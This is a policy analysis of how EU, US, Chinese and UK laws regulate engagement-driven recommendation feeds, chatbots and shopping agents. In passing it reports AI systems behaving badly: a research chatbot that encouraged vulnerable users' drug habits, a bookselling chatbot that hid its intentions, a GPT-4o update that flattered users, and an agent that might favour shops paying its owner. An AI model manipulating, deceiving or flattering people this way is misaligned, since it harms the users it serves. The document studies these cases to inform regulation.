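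The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and manipulation comes first in the list. The Act counts software that infers from data how to produce recommendations as an AI system, so most modern feeds fall under it. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

| Condition | An ordinary engagement feed |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Doubtful. Users can see every post, though not why the system chose it |
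| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful for most users, more plausible for compulsive use |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Often met |
| This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Hard to show for a typical user |

The third condition requires a treatment effect, meaning that the person does something they would not otherwise have done. The viewer who watches the compilation of accidents at midnight, and would hardly ever have looked for it, easily meets this condition. The other conditions matter because anyone who buys a better toothbrush because of a good advertisement meets it too.

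The word "purposefully" in the Act is hard to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from clicks. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention, and the Act partly avoids the question. Its introduction says that the significant harm need not be intended, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training. The introduction also says that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself, and a company could argue that ranking by predicted watch time is just as ordinary.

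The harm condition is probably the biggest obstacle. The field experiments found effects on attitudes of around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and losing half an hour of sleep once is not a significant harm. But the Act recognises harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could point to months of lost sleep. The regulator would then have to separate the feed's contribution from other causes.

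Article 5(1)(b) looks more promising for a case about children. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique. It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness or tiredness doesn't obviously count as a vulnerability.

Some systems in the experiments come closer than a feed does to meeting the ban's conditions. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that identified the few users who would welcome encouragement of a drug habit and encouraged them. It would arguably meet every condition if somebody released it. The bookselling chatbot that hid its intentions meets the first condition and perhaps the next two, but a disappointing e-book isn't a significant harm. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide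 turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have used the ban against a feed, so there is no sign yet that it has changed how any feed works.

### An off switch, and a fight over the default

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. Parliament had asked for legislation of this kind in a December 2023 resolution, according to its summary of the file, *Digital Fairness Act*.

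The proposal's Article 10 repeats much of the wording of the DSA's Article 25 but extends it to every business with an online interface. A blacklist bans ten deceptive practices outright, including fake notifications. The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision. Consumer law mostly protects decisions to buy, so without this clarification it might not cover a person's decision to watch one more video.

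Article 17 of the proposal deals with addictive design. It covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily streaks and some AI interactions, and companies would mostly have to provide a way to turn them off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and a September proposal on children.

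The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through repeated, tiresome choices. Her organisation, European Digital Rights, campaigns for stricter rules. She adds that 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred an opt-in system.

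The Commission's position is hard to reconcile with its own enforcement. In July it told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, but four months later it proposed a general law that would require only a switch to turn them off. One possible explanation is that a platform with tens of millions of users creates greater risks than a small app does. But few people bother to choose a feed, which suggests that the default matters a great deal in either case. A company could also make the switch hard to find, or reset it, as Meta did with its unprofiled feed. The proposal addresses this with a separate ban on undermining the rules through design, which *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists among the proposal's outright prohibitions.

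Critics on the other side think the whole category is a mistake. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause one. It asks whether gripping books and television would count as addictive too. Apple, Google and TikTok instead argued in the consultation that existing law already deals with the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

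ITIF has a fair point about the word, but the case for a switch that turns off autoplay and endless scrolling doesn't depend on users being ill. Most people in the screen-time experiment chose to limit their phone use, which suggests that many would want such a switch. Nobody has shown that it would bring their use down to the level they want, and the system would still rank content the same way.

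The September proposal, the EU KIDS Act, does deal with ranking and would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend things to children. Officials told Martin that this rule came directly from the TikTok investigation. Because the rule says "solely", a platform might comply by adding one survey question to its formula. Smalley (2026) explains in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that, under the proposal, children under 13 could not have social media accounts, and those aged 13 to 15 could have only limited ones attached to a parent's, with an hour of use a day. This proposal too needs the agreement of Parliament and the member states. For now, Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms to protect minors, and guidelines from July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders for them, according to Galissaire (2026),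 in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*.

### Two American verdicts

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, so much of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, makes these suits difficult because it stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Lawyers have therefore challenged the design of the apps or what companies said about them.

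In March 2026 two juries found against Meta within days of each other. In New Mexico, a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood said that their design had made her a compulsive user and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta disputed both verdicts and said it would appeal.

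Jurors in the Los Angeles trial saw internal documents with old company targets for increasing the time people spent in the apps, and estimates of how many children under 13 were using Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since moved away from targets for time spent. The documents are good evidence of what managers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the apps did to this one woman. To judge that, the jury had to weigh her history and expert testimony.

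Neither verdict required Meta to change its ranking. The New Mexico case was mainly about sexual exploitation and what Meta told the public, and the award in Los Angeles was money. That award could still affect design, since thousands of similar claims are waiting and a company may prefer changing an app to losing them one at a time. A court has to issue an injunction to order a change directly. New Mexico's case went on to a second stage, before a judge, about such remedies.

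Critics of the verdicts argue that design can't be separated from content. People keep scrolling only if the feed interests them, so on this view a jury that blames endless scrolling is indirectly blaming the videos, which are other people's speech. This is partly right, but the same videos can affect people differently depending on how they are arranged. The TikTok case rests on the difference between one sad video and three hundred in a row, and a company can change the arrangement without silencing anyone who made the videos.

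### Is a feed speech or a mirror?

The First Amendment protects a platform's choice of how to arrange a feed from the government if that choice is speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The US Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does, when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. But the majority said it was not ruling on feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and not to any standards of the platform's own.

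California's SB 976 largely concerns a question the Court left open. The law defines an "addictive feed" by its use of personal data, with exceptions for cases such as accounts the user has chosen to follow. Platforms need a parent's verifiable consent to give a minor such a feed. By default, minors get an unpersonalised feed and a limit of an hour a day. By 2027, companies must assess which users are minors.

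Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions, and Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his reasoning, which rests on a distinction between moderation and personalisation. A platform that bans posts about self-harm makes a value judgment, whereas a platform that shows someone cat videos does so because a model predicts that the person will watch them. Davila wrote that the personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

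The refusal means the companies had not shown they were likely to win. It isn't a final ruling on the law, and the case can continue.

The distinction is less clear in software than in the opinion, because most commercial feeds combine predictions about users with the company's own judgments in a single score. X's formula uses predictions, but the company chooses their weights, and Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions looks very much like a value judgment. A company that wanted the protection of *Moody* could add more of its own standards to the formula and say so. A bridging feed, which ranks posts by an explicit idea of what is good for people, would have a stronger claim to be speech than one that only maximises watch time.

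"Mirror" is also a poor description of what the experiments found, because Twitter's ranking picked political posts that users said they wanted less, and seven weeks of X's algorithm shifted some of its users' opinions. This criticism won't help the companies much, though, because the state has a better reason to regulate a feed that changes its users than one that only reflects them.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled in a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a "blackout challenge" from her feed. Relying on *Moody*, it held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only other people's speech, did not protect them. If other courts agree, calling its ranking speech will help a company defeat laws like California's SB 976 but make it harder to defeat a parent's lawsuit over a child's death. It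 is too soon to know how SB 976 has affected teenagers' feeds.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. The state also uses the rules to influence users itself, by requiring companies to promote "mainstream values".

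Large Chinese apps added the switch immediately. The ban on inducing addiction seems to have had less effect on what their systems were trained to do. A year later, Kuaishou was using a system trained to bring people back to the app as soon as possible. The word "addiction" is vague enough that the regulator may not think this breaks the ban.

In December 2025, China's regulator drafted rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional contact. Under the draft, providers may not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives or create dependence, and they must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The first rule directly limits what the services can be designed to achieve. The second resembles the sleep reminders that kept Chinese viewers up, though a plain pop-up is less likely to backfire because a recommender can't count it as a new interest.

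The British approach is closer to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services must assess and reduce the risks that their algorithms pose to children. Codes from the regulator, Ofcom, in force since July 2025, call for recommenders to keep the most harmful material out of children's feeds and show them less of certain other kinds. These rules regulate what a feed contains but not what it is optimized for, so companies can still make a feed of harmless videos as absorbing as they like. Britain has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* mentions as a precedent for the EU's plan.

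### What reaches chatbots and agents

Most of these laws have a feed in mind, and some apply to a chatbot or a shopping agent only by accident.

| Law or proposal | What it mainly regulates | Chatbots and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Disclosure, interface and outcome | Only where they work as a platform or search engine |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Technique and outcome | Yes, both |
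| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Interface | Yes, with some rules for each |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Access, interface and objective, for minors | Chatbots |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds for minors | No |
| China's rules | Disclosure, interface and objective | Chatbots, under the newer rules |
| UK Online Safety Act | Outcome, mainly for children | Some chatbots, such as those that search the web |

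The chatbot rules focus on emotional attachment. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the KIDS Act, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires the chatbots to remind minors regularly that they are talking to software and should take a break. These rules would not have covered the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made a general assistant flatter adults. A regulator might try to use the AI Act, but would have to prove that the flattery significantly harmed someone.

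Agents are even harder to fit into these laws. The Digital Fairness Act has rules on agents that act for consumers, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether these would give people a high level of protection. An agent that buys a lamp has no autoplay to disable or feed to put in chronological order. If it prefers shops that pay its owner, a rule about manipulative interfaces may not help, because the approval screen can still describe the lamp accurately.

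Since 2022, EU consumer law has banned showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher place. It is uncertain whether an AI agent's choice of a single product counts as a search result, but extending the ban to cover it would be a modest change. Users would then know that money had affected the choice, though not which product the agent would have picked without the payment.
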